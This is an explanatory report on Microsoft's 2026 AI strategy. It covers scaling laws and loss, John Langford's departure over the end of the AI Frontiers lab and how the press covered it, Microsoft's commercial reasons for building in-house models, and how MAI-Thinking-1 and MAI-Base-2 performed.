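# Scaling existing models versus exploratory research in Microsoft's 2026 AI strategy

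## What are scaling and exploratory research, and who does each at Microsoft?

Companies that train large AI models can improve their next model in two broad ways. Scaling means using more computation, more data and a larger model while leaving the method largely unchanged. Exploratory research, also called open-ended research, means looking for new methods whose payoff is uncertain and which no product plan yet requires. The balance between the two became a public dispute at Microsoft in November 2026, when the machine-learning researcher John Langford left the company. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) described the leaders of its Microsoft AI division as believers in scaling who do not want research.

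### From text to loss

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model's basic operation is to predict the next token. Microsoft AI's model MAI-Thinking-1 has a list of 200,019 possible tokens, according to the division's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*.

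A model computes each prediction through a long chain of arithmetic, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, but it uses only about 35 billion, called the active parameters, to process any one token. This is because half of its layers each contain 512 alternative blocks ("experts") and send each token through only 8 of them.

Training sets a model's parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, the model predicts each next token in enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. This stage usually takes weeks or months, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For MAI-Thinking-1, the main pre-training phase covered 30 trillion tokens and ran on about 8,000 specialised chips.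 The resulting model has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text, but pre-training doesn't specify how it should behave as an assistant or work through a long task.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scoring can be automatic, since a program can check an answer or run the code. Scores for tone and helpfulness are usually based on human preferences. Microsoft AI ran this stage for thousands of steps, during which its model learned to write out intermediate reasoning before answering.

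Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for every token of pre-training. With 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, that comes to roughly 6 × 10^24 operations.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. For each token, it takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The result is 0.69 for a probability of one in two, 2.30 for one in ten, and zero for a probability of one. The loss is the average of these values over many tokens. A low loss does not guarantee a useful assistant, but loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly as models grow, so developers use it to guide development.

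### The scaling law

Kaplan and his co-workers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained language models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss falls along a regular curve as compute grows. The version that Microsoft AI now fits to its own models is

L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, which more compute does not lower. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible part. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Some loss is irreducible because text is not fully predictable. For example, nobody can predict the first word of an unseen document with certainty, so the best a model can do is learn how often documents begin with each word.

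If α = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Each doubling of compute multiplies it by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97, a cut of about 3%. Halving the reducible part takes twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute.

That last figure is probably much too pessimistic because the exponent behind it, 0.05, comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their curve without a floor. Their exponent therefore describes the whole loss, not just the reducible part. Fits that include the floor, E, give larger exponents. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) derive exponents between 0.155 and 0.178 from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla. With those exponents, ten times the compute removes 30 to 34% of the reducible loss, and doubling the compute removes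 10 to 12%. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute.

The two results conflict less than they seem to because the larger percentage applies to a smaller quantity. To check this, Pearce and Song simulated data from the Chinchilla curve at the small model sizes of the 2020 study, counted compute as that study did, and fitted the formula without a floor. They got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, close to one of the original estimates, 0.057.

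Whichever exponent is right, returns diminish, because each equal percentage cut requires multiplying compute again rather than adding a fixed amount. But they diminish predictably, which makes scaling attractive to the people who approve chip purchases. A company can fit the curve to small, cheap models and estimate what a large one will achieve before paying for it. That estimate is still an extrapolation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that a scaling law may summarise observed behaviour without fully explaining what causes it.

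### What a better method is worth

The same formula can measure the value of a new method. Suppose the new method is twice as efficient as the old one, so that with compute C it reaches the loss for which the old method needs 2C. That loss is A·(2C)^(−α) + E. With α = 0.05, either switching to the new method or doubling the compute used with the old one cuts the reducible loss by about 3%. Researchers often report their results as this kind of compute ratio. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, reports it as a "compute multiplier", and Microsoft AI uses a similar measure, which it calls efficiency gain.

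A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Kaplan and his co-workers concluded that a model's shape matters little. In one of their examples, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. By their exponent, though, a 3% difference in loss is worth about 1.8 times the compute. That difference looks small on a graph spanning seven orders of magnitude, but it adds a lot to the cost of training.

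A method that is twice as good at every scale has in effect lowered A. Some methods might instead improve α or E. If a new design raised α from 0.05 to 0.06, and both curves had the same starting point and the same floor, its advantage would grow with scale. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the old method would need about 4 times as much compute to match it, and after a millionfold increase, about 16 times as much. A design that lowered the floor, E, would eventually reach losses that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute. This second case is plausible because Pearce and Song list limitations of the learning algorithm, along with noise in the task, among the possible sources of the floor.

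Microsoft AI warns that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute increases, so a method that looks twice as efficient on a small model may give no benefit on a large one. Checking this also takes compute, so anyone proposing a new method has to ask for a share of the machines that could otherwise be training the next big model.

### A spectrum of work

Scaling and exploratory research are two ends of a range. Scaling means buying more compute to train a bigger model, or to train the same one for longer. The method does not change, although keeping thousands of chips working together is difficult engineering.

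The next step is to refine the data. Microsoft AI, for instance, repeatedly removed duplicate passages from its training text because they use up training without teaching the model anything new. It also tested how best to present particular sources, and found that Wikipedia's raw markup gave better results than the cleaned text, despite being about three times as long.

Between scaling and exploratory research, engineers test small changes to a known design. For example, to decide how many experts MAI-Thinking-1 should have, Microsoft AI trained families of models with 256, 512 and 1,024 experts. It found that efficiency kept improving with the number of experts, and chose 512 as a compromise between quality and running cost.

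The research furthest from scaling develops new designs, which change what the model computes, and new training objectives, which change what it is trained to predict. Langford and several colleagues in New York worked on projects of this kind, including a training objective called Next Latent and a recursive variant of the transformer, the standard design of today's language models.

Work can move along this range over time. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training (the stages after pre-training, including reinforcement learning) and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Having a model spend compute on intermediate steps before it answers was a new technique until recently, and is now another thing to scale. Microsoft AI designed its reinforcement learning to give a steady gain each time the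 effort is multiplied.

The dispute at Microsoft is partly about how much of this range counts as research. Microsoft AI describes its approach as "science-driven" and wants every decision to be testable by experiment. By that standard, the comparison of expert counts is research, because it had a controlled set-up and an outcome that nobody knew in advance. Langford, by contrast, writes that most of the effort in a scaling-only organisation goes into getting, making and refining data, which he regards as quite a step away from what his own group did. The expert-count experiment would not count as exploratory research either, because it served a model that Microsoft AI already meant to build. A division can run many careful experiments and still do very little exploration, so much of what the two sides say could be an accurate description of the same workplace.

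### The organisations and Langford

Rick Rashid founded Microsoft Research, the company's research organisation, in 1991. Igor Tsyganskiy succeeded Peter Lee as its head in 2026, according to a profile by AI Engineer. The AI Frontiers lab started there in October 2023, according to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, and grew to about 50 people by Langford's count. Much of its work concerned agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It produced AutoGen, a framework for coordinating several agents; Fara, a family of models that operate a computer; and the Phi family of small language models. In September 2026 the lab moved into Microsoft AI, a much larger division, and Microsoft Research announced that the lab would pursue the same "agentic and model research" there. Mustafa Suleyman heads Microsoft AI and, like some of the division's other leaders, came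 from the start-up Inflection. Ali Farhadi leads the Superintelligence team, which builds Microsoft's own frontier models, meaning models at or near the best existing level of ability. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reports that Farhadi describes the long-term mission as self-sufficiency, which makes sense because Microsoft has relied on models from its partner OpenAI for many of its AI products.

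In principle, Microsoft AI used to train the large models while Microsoft Research did exploratory research. AI Frontiers never fitted this division neatly because it released working tools as well as papers. Since September, Microsoft AI has itself been divided between scaling and exploratory research.

Langford was a founding member of Microsoft Research New York and is the principal developer of Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine-learning system, according to the speaker notes for Daumé and Langford's workshop *Vowpal Wabbit*. The board page for the International Conference on Machine Learning (2021), one of the field's main meetings, lists him as president.

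## What did John Langford say when he left, and how was it reported?

Langford posted *The End of AI Frontiers* on his blog on 6 November 2026. The post is about a thousand words long and makes its main charge against Microsoft AI in one sentence: "The core philosophy there is scaling, and aggressively not research." Most of the rest is about how a company should organise research and treat the people who do it. That part got less attention, but it affects how to read the charge.

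### Why the lab existed

Langford begins by criticising Microsoft Research. In 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, he decided that research there needed more organisation than usual. He thought a person working alone on a clever idea would probably finish too late, because other groups were putting far more people and money behind theirs. The result would also be unconvincing. To show that a new training method is better, a researcher has to compare it with a strong baseline, a model trained in the existing way, which one person could not build.

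Several colleagues agreed, and together they set up AI Frontiers. Langford describes its way of choosing projects as in the "messy middle" between orders from above and individual initiative. The lab often ran short of compute. Its members kept a code repository that was open by default to everyone in Microsoft Research, and put a working pipeline for pre-training small models in it. Langford knew of at least three other efforts to build one, none in a repository that the whole organisation could see.

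Langford thinks new ideas need teams, shared code and proper baselines, rather than researchers working alone. Microsoft AI's leaders would presumably agree with much of that, but they disagree with him about what such a team should work on.

### The charge against Microsoft AI

Microsoft moved the lab into Microsoft AI in early September 2026. Langford accepts that this could make sense on the surface, because combining two AI groups can concentrate effort and each was ahead of the other in some areas. In his view, the problem was the leaders who had come from Inflection, most of whose staff Microsoft had hired in 2024.

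One of the two claims in his ten-word sentence is that these leaders believe in scaling. Langford finds this understandable, since bigger models do make better predictions and, for a business, "returns to scale are far more predictable than returns to research". He concedes this against his own side, which suggests that he is trying to describe his opponents fairly.

Langford also claims, with the word "aggressively", that the leaders actively oppose research rather than merely rank it second. He gives much less evidence for this. He writes that while he was in the division he could not get new methods into use "or even seriously considered", and that there was "plenty of evidence" that its leaders did not really want his group. He describes none of that evidence, such as a meeting, a refused request for compute or a cancelled project, so a reader can't tell whether the leaders studied his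 ideas and rejected them, declined to look at them, or were busy with a model whose design they had already fixed.

Langford spent at most about two months in the division. Pre-training one large model can take that long, and developers avoid changing its design partway through, so even leaders who liked his methods might not have used any of them in a model by November. His failure to get a serious hearing is better evidence of how leaders viewed his methods, because a hearing takes little time, but only he and the people he approached can confirm it.

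Langford is a good witness to what happened to the lab and how people received his proposals, since he helped found it and went through the move. Where his facts can be checked against Microsoft's pages, they hold up. He puts the lab at about 50 people, and in July Microsoft Research listed 53 on its team. He is less well placed to describe what the leaders of a much larger division believe, or what its other teams were trying. He also has a stake in the answer, since he had just lost his lab and wanted the division to adopt his own group's methods.

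Langford also limits his charge to "the ex-Inflection leadership" and names nobody. That description fits Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, who co-founded Inflection, but not Farhadi, the head of the Superintelligence team, who previously ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Farhadi had told Foley in August, before the move, that his plans included self-sufficiency and tuning Microsoft's models for particular industries. Those plans could be carried out with or without new methods.

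A year before Langford's post, Suleyman said something close to the opposite of what Langford reports. When he announced the Superintelligence team, he said he was "looking at folks with more fundamental research capabilities", according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). The interview was meant to launch the team and no doubt to attract recruits, and a company can hire people with research skills and then have them work on scaling. Still, his remark is hard to reconcile with hostility to all research. It is easier to believe a weaker version of the charge, that some leaders of Microsoft AI saw no place in their plans for the kind of research Langford did.

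Langford calls the focus on scaling "both misdirected and not fun". The second complaint is a fair reason to leave a job, but it has no bearing on whether the strategy is wrong. He thinks that people who have to balance two goals, such as size and innovation, often find it easier to adopt one completely and drop the other. As an example of what the division is passing up, he cites experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, on a design related to one of his group's.

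### Why he did not go back

Langford talked to people at Microsoft Research about returning and saw two obstacles.

The first obstacle was that his work would have "no path to real use". If the leaders of Microsoft AI would not consider his methods while he worked in their division, they were unlikely to take them from outside it. This obstacle is only as certain as the earlier claim it depends on. His concern with practical use does fit his career. His Microsoft Research biography lists projects including Captcha, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs, and contextual bandit learning, in which a system improves by observing the results of its own choices. In 2019 he appeared on a company podcast about reinforcement learning "for the real world".

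The second obstacle was what he calls a breakdown of the "basic deal" at Microsoft Research, that people who do good work can expect good things to happen. As far as he can tell, the lab did good work, and Microsoft then moved it without its consent. He expects more such moves until the leaders of Microsoft Research find the will to organise. Companies often reorganise staff without asking them, so he is not alleging anything improper. But a researcher with a choice of employers will care whether a successful lab is likely to stay where it is.

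Langford's second complaint is that Microsoft Research failed to protect its own lab. He does not say who decided on the transfer. Microsoft Research had recently changed leaders, and Lee, its former head, announced around the end of September that he was leaving Microsoft, as Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*.

### What Microsoft announced, and what "over" can mean

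"So AI Frontiers is over," Langford writes near the end. Almost eight weeks earlier, on 14 September, Microsoft Research had posted a cheerful notice on the lab's page saying the lab would continue the same research inside Microsoft AI. The notice, written as "we", calls Microsoft AI a "natural fit" because of its focus on humanist superintelligence, Suleyman's name for highly capable AI that is safe and serves people. It ends with a promise of more news about the transition.

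The notice predates Langford's comments, so it can't be a reply to them. It is a statement of intent from the first days after the move, before anyone could know how the move would turn out. Microsoft Research was already using the page's phrase "freedom to pursue high-impact ideas" to describe the lab before the move and left it in place, so the phrase is no evidence about conditions inside Microsoft AI.

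Langford and Microsoft may not disagree about the facts. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities*, published on 15 November, notes that Langford does not say whether he means the original group or the broader lab. "Over" could refer to the lab as an organisation, its leadership or its work.

The original AI Frontiers ended as an organisation in September. It had been a lab inside Microsoft Research that largely chose its own projects, and it lost that position when it became part of another division. Microsoft's notice does not contradict this. Some of its staff remained, however. Langford writes that he "situated" his people as best he could, wishes those he leaves behind well, and says there will be no internships with them in the coming year.

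What happened to the rest of the leadership team is much less clear. Langford writes that every other founding member "seems to have come to a similar conclusion". He names none of them, and "seems" suggests that he was partly guessing. He could mean that they had decided to leave or that they had already left.

Several of the likely people are easy to identify. Ece Kamar was managing director of AI Frontiers and Ahmed Awadallah a senior research manager there by January 2024, when both took part in Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024). Rafah Hosn helped create the organisation and worked closely with its leadership team, according to her Microsoft Research profile. In July 2026 all three were still on the lab's staff list, with Kamar as corporate vice president and lab director. EconoTimes found Kamar still listed as director in mid-November. That is weak evidence that she had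 stayed, because companies are often slow to update such pages, but none of the three seems to have announced a departure. Langford's remark may well be true, but for now it is one former colleague's impression.

The work has probably ended on some projects but not others. The lab's page still lists three research areas after the move, all about agents, and Langford never claims that this work has stopped. He does say that he could not get anyone in Microsoft AI to take seriously the kind of work he and his New York colleagues did.

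The September notice contains a small hint of the same split. In July the lab's page listed Dion, a training algorithm connected with the New York work, among its past projects. The notice lists seven projects or families of models that the lab has "shipped", including AutoGen, Phi and Fara, but not Dion. The omission is weak evidence, because the list is promotional and the notice also mentions research on efficient language models, which could cover such work. But if the agent projects continued and the New York projects did not, it could be true both that the lab's research was going on, as Microsoft announced, and that AI Frontiers was over, as Langford wrote.

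### How the reports changed the story

Three of the reports appeared on 8 November, two days after the post. *Microsofts KI-Labor AI Frontiers endet laut Mitgründer Langford* (Dobler, 2026), on the German trade site Dr. Web, properly attributes the news to Langford in its headline, which means "Microsoft's AI lab AI Frontiers is ending, according to co-founder Langford". According to the summary beneath the headline, the article will explain what the change means for companies that build products with AutoGen, a practical question that Langford does not discuss.

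The Egyptian newspaper Youm7 reported the departure more dramatically, calling it a blow to AI research in its headline. The article describes Langford as the founder of a group that he says several people organised. It presents the affair as a disagreement inside Microsoft over whether to build larger, more powerful models or invest in new research ideas. This summarises Langford's views reasonably well, but it turns his complaint about some leaders of one division into a dispute about the direction of the whole company. Youm7 also mentions a post on X in which Langford called the experience hard and painful.

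*Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research*, a blog post by O'Shei (2026), departs furthest from Langford's original post. O'Shei, a developer who also teaches at a university in Paris, cites Langford's post as the only source but states several claims more strongly or broadly than Langford did.

| What Langford wrote | O'Shei's version |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft moved the lab into Microsoft AI, and "AI Frontiers is over" | Microsoft "has dissolved" the group |
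| The other founding leaders each seem "to have come to a similar conclusion" | Langford left "alongside several founding researchers" |
| In a scaling-only organisation, most of the effort goes into data | Data and compute came before new designs "or agent frameworks like AutoGen" |
| A variant of one design "might be comparable to a model of twice the size" | Such designs "can halve training and inference requirements" |
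| He does not want to work where his own research has no path to use | Exploratory work "cannot survive" without a clear path to production |

The first change matters most. Microsoft announced a transfer under which the lab's work would continue, whereas dissolving the lab would have meant deciding to stop that work. Langford thinks the transfer ended the lab as he knew it, but he does not say that Microsoft ordered it to end. The change from "might be" to "can" also matters, because it presents a saving suggested by one company's experiments as an established fact.

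EconoTimes was slower to report and more careful. It presented Langford's post alongside Microsoft's notice, included his concession about predictable returns, and noted that he had co-authored the paper on one of the designs he praises. Like O'Shei, it left out his complaint that Microsoft moved the lab without the lab's consent. Readers of either account would get a story about scaling versus research and would not learn that Langford was also disappointed in Microsoft Research.

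Langford considered going back to Microsoft Research but doubted that anything he developed there would reach a Microsoft product. Nothing in his post supports the broader reading that Microsoft has given up on new ideas altogether, and considering a return would make little sense if Microsoft Research had stopped doing research.

### Replies and debate

Neither Suleyman nor Farhadi seems to have answered Langford in public, and EconoTimes quotes no response from anyone at Microsoft. We can't infer much from their silence, since companies rarely argue with former employees over a blog post, but the only account of how Microsoft AI's leaders treated the lab therefore comes from someone who left. Langford doesn't name a new employer in the post, writing only that many other people can see the value of research.

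Langford's post prompted little visible debate. Apart from Youm7, only small sites covered it, and no large English-language outlet seems to have followed up with its own reporting. The facts about the dispute in O'Shei's and EconoTimes' articles come from the post and from pages Microsoft had already published, and neither article quotes a second person from the lab. The only comment on the post on Langford's blog, left anonymously the next day, is about an out-of-date link on another page.

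## Why did Microsoft start building its own large models, and how good are they?

Until 2025, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI limited how large a model Microsoft could train. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI in exchange for the right to reuse its models (Holmes, *Meet MAI-1*). Under the partnership's terms, Microsoft could not pursue its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, or train any model above a certain compute threshold (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*).

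### From the OpenAI contract to self-sufficiency

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024. Soon afterwards, Holmes reported that Suleyman was overseeing MAI-1, the first in-house model since the OpenAI investment that would be large enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft trained the version it previewed in August 2025 on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI used more than 100,000 for Grok, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. Goldman and Kahn don't give the contract's threshold, so it is unclear whether the contract or the budget kept the model small.

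Suleyman told Semafor that training a model well increasingly depended on choosing the right data and not wasting compute on tokens that do little to improve it. That approach suits a team that can't simply buy more compute, and Microsoft AI kept it after the limits ended.

The two companies lifted the limits in 2025, and on 6 November Suleyman announced the Superintelligence team, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft could now pursue superintelligence itself while still working closely with OpenAI. He said his division had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year and would need several more years to achieve it. Farhadi also described self-sufficiency as the long-term mission in Foley's August 2026 interview, restating a policy that was older than his team.

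In March 2026, Microsoft gave the Copilot assistants to a new joint team, which left Suleyman to concentrate on models. In early April he said Microsoft aimed to reach the state of the art in text, images and audio "certainly by 2027", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement further the same month. On 2 June, Microsoft AI announced seven models, including MAI-Thinking-1, at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. Suleyman said that day that Microsoft had been "set free" from its contract with OpenAI only about six months earlier and that these were very early days, according to nextgengadgetsai's *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026), a repost of a VentureBeat article.

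In October the division announced that it had pre-trained a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, and in November it released seven more products. AI Frontiers had joined the division in September. At that point the division had been free to build frontier models for less than a year and had promised to catch up with the leaders by 2027.

### The commercial case

Microsoft would have good reasons to build its own models even if they were somewhat worse than its partners' models. When one of its Copilot products uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, that company gets some of the revenue. When the product uses a Microsoft model, Microsoft keeps the margin (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*). Training a model is expensive, but Microsoft pays that cost once and then saves a little on every request. It has more to gain from this than most companies because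 few handle as many requests.

Microsoft's executives make the same argument in public. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors in July that using a wider range of models was "a margin improvement opportunity". Suleyman said that Microsoft pays Anthropic a lot and wants to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost", as quoted in The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*. By July, Microsoft was reportedly replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own to save money, according to *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026).

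Ehsan puts Microsoft's capital spending at $115.95 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and its AI revenue at more than $37 billion a year. That spending covers far more than Microsoft AI, including data centres for cloud customers, and Suleyman has declined to say how many chips his own team has. But investors want a return on all of it. In April, after the worst quarter for Microsoft's shares since the 2008 financial crisis, VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models* described a set of cheap in-house models as Suleyman's first answer to that pressure.

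In-house models also improve Microsoft's bargaining position with OpenAI. If OpenAI raises its prices, Microsoft can move some of the work to its own models. For this purpose, the models only have to be good enough to make the threat of switching credible. Microsoft still benefits if OpenAI thrives, because it owns a stake in the company that Ehsan values at $135 billion and earns cloud revenue from it.

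Owning the model also helps with the products. Microsoft designs an AI chip, the Maia 200, and can fit the chip and the model to each other. Suleyman reported a 1.4-fold gain in performance per watt from running MAI models on it. Microsoft can also adapt a model to a specific job. It tuned one for Excel and reported results comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with up to ten times the efficiency, although the tenfold figure is a projection from list prices, according to a footnote. Customers can also tune the models and keep the results private.

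Another market for Microsoft's models is customers who worry about where a model's abilities came from. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, and says in its technical report that it used no text written by language models in pre-training. It concedes that abilities copied from another model are "faster to acquire". Microsoft was in a hurry and had years of access to OpenAI's models, so the decision to use a slower method suggests that the division doesn't always take the quickest known route.

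The main weakness in the commercial case is quality. A cheap model that fails at a task can cost more than an expensive one that succeeds, because someone has to find and fix its mistakes. But much office work and routine programming doesn't need the best model, and for that work the case is strong. A competent version of what other companies already sell would deliver most of the savings, so the case doesn't depend on inventing anything.

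### "Intelligence is now a function of compute"

Suleyman stated the division's outlook most clearly in his June keynote, published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). He said that the compute behind frontier models had grown a trillionfold in 15 years and would grow another thousandfold in the next few. He also said that the scaling laws were holding and that "intelligence is now a function of compute."

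With the exponents that Pearce and Song derived, a company that can afford a thousandfold increase in compute could remove 66 to 71% of the reducible loss without changing its methods.

Suleyman's sentence makes more sense as a planning rule than as a literal claim that any two models trained with the same compute are equally capable. Compute is the ingredient that Microsoft's management can buy in bulk, with a fair idea of what it will get. The literal claim is false, and the rest of the speech shows that he doesn't believe it. He went on to announce MAI-Code-1-Flash, a programming model with 5 billion parameters, which scored 51% on a coding test where MAI-Thinking-1, with 35 billion active parameters, scored 53%. Careful tuning for one kind of work had made up for most of the difference in size.

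This plan makes sense for a late entrant. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already shown that the standard recipe works and roughly how much compute it needs. Microsoft had the money and the data centres, and it could hire people who had followed the recipe before. Suleyman's team included researchers from all three companies and from Meta. But Microsoft was short of time. Betting on an untested design that failed would have left it further behind while it was still paying Anthropic. If a model built in the standard way disappoints, engineers can compare it with similar models to look for the fault. Langford's concession that returns to scale are more predictable than returns to research applies especially to a company in this position.

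The plan's weakness is that the leading AI companies keep improving their models. A company that uses their methods with a similar budget can expect at best to match them. That would satisfy Hood and probably most Copilot customers, but not Suleyman, who told Bloomberg that "we must deliver the absolute frontier". To do that, he would have to outspend his rivals or find something they don't have.

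### How good was MAI-Thinking-1?

Microsoft AI's first reasoning model was good for its size, and the division compared it mainly with models that were a few months old. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) reports results on programming, mathematics and human preference.

In the programming test, SWE-Bench Pro, a model has to fix a fault or add a feature in real software projects, and automatic tests check whether the changed program works. MAI-Thinking-1 solved 52.8% of the tasks, which Microsoft AI described as level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. However, Microsoft AI took its rivals' scores from documents those companies had published and didn't rerun their models. Scores depend partly on the software surrounding the model, including the tools it can use and the number of steps it may take, so differences in that software could account for a gap of a few points in either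 direction.

The mathematics test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 papers, an average of about 29 correct answers out of 30. The questions and solutions had been on the web for over a year, so the model may have read them during training. However, Microsoft AI tried to remove test material from the training data, and the model scored 94.5% on the 2026 papers, less than one question lower. Memory therefore probably explains little of the result. Because MAI-Thinking-1 gets so few questions wrong, the test can't show how it compares with much better models. Suleyman called the test "the key measure" of general reasoning, which seems too strong a claim for a school mathematics contest.

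The third comparison is the hardest to interpret. The data company Surge had professional raters compare answers from MAI-Thinking-1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-range model at the time, without knowing which was which. Across 1,276 tasks, some with several turns of conversation, the raters preferred Microsoft's model. Microsoft AI's announcement gives no percentage. With that many tasks, even a 53% to 47% preference would be statistically distinguishable from a tie, so the preference could have been clear or very slight. The result is still useful because the raters judged whether answers helped with ordinary requests, which neither of the other tests measures.

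These were strong results for a division's first reasoning model, especially one trained without copying from anyone else's. They put Microsoft a few months behind the leading companies in programming, but showed little about the model's ability in mathematics beyond the level of a school contest.

### A quarter of the compute

MAI-Base-2 is much larger than MAI-Thinking-1. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, so it uses about 2.3 times as much compute per token. Microsoft trained it for 38 days in August and September on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, about twice as many as it had used for the earlier model. Microsoft AI (2026) announced it on 15 October in a post called *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*.

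At a staff meeting the same day, Suleyman went further than the post. He said that Microsoft now had a stronger pre-trained model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that training it had taken a quarter of the compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Business Insider's report of his remarks.

He was comparing base models, which have only been through pre-training. OpenAI's was code-named Spud. OpenAI had built all of GPT-5.6 on it, including Sol, the best of the three versions released in July, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*. The test measured how well each model predicts patterns in information, which amounts to comparing their loss. Microsoft ran it privately, using technical information about OpenAI's models that few other companies would have. Microsoft declined to comment to Business Insider, and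 OpenAI did not reply.

MAI-Base-2 was still in post-training, so there was no assistant built on it to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman did not tell his staff that Microsoft had a better assistant, although headlines about a "better model" suggest he did.

His claim was about efficiency rather than size. If Microsoft reached a lower loss with a quarter of the compute, its method was at least four times as efficient as OpenAI's. By Pearce and Song's exponents, a fourfold gain in efficiency cuts the reducible loss by 19 to 22% with equal compute. Such a gain has to come from better data, a better design or a better way of training, not from more chips, so the claim, if true, counts against the view that Microsoft AI only scales. It also counts against Suleyman's slogan from June, because a fourfold difference in efficiency means that compute alone doesn't determine a model's ability.

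One reason to be careful with the fourfold gain is that Microsoft trained its model later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, so it had finished pre-training the base model before Microsoft began its run in August. Methods improve every month across the industry, so a later model should need less compute to reach the same loss. Some of the gain would then be ordinary progress that OpenAI had probably also made by October.

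"Compute" could also mean either arithmetic operations or hours of chip time, and newer chips do more operations per hour. OpenAI's total might include restarted runs that Microsoft left out of its own. These points can't be settled from the reported remarks, and neither company has published the two totals.

Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 needed a twelfth of the compute of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Ehsan, the announcement said MAI-Base-2 was 4 to 12 times as efficient as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, so Suleyman used the top of the range. If he did the same with the OpenAI comparison, a quarter may be the most flattering of several possible figures.

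I still expect some real advantage in efficiency, because Suleyman had reason to be careful about belittling OpenAI, a partner in which Microsoft owns a large stake and which could contradict him.

### What a loss of 0.819 means

Five weeks later, Suleyman said Microsoft's base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). The score is the model's log-perplexity, another name for loss. Suleyman was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that frontier companies report this measure as a basis for shared safety limits. Faisal calls the model MAI-2 Base, but it is almost certainly October's MAI-Base-2.

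By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, has a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. If these are averages per token in natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and MAI-2 Base about 44%. (These are geometric means, the kind of average that corresponds to a loss.) The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was a large one for users, even though it raised this probability by only about three percentage points. By this measure, MAI-2 Base improves on GPT-4 by slightly more than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5.

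Microsoft is behind OpenAI's newest models by the same measure. Based on Kaplan's exponent, it would need about 1.6 times the compute to get from 0.819 to 0.8, and more to match models already below 0.8. This is a modest gap for a company with Microsoft's budget.

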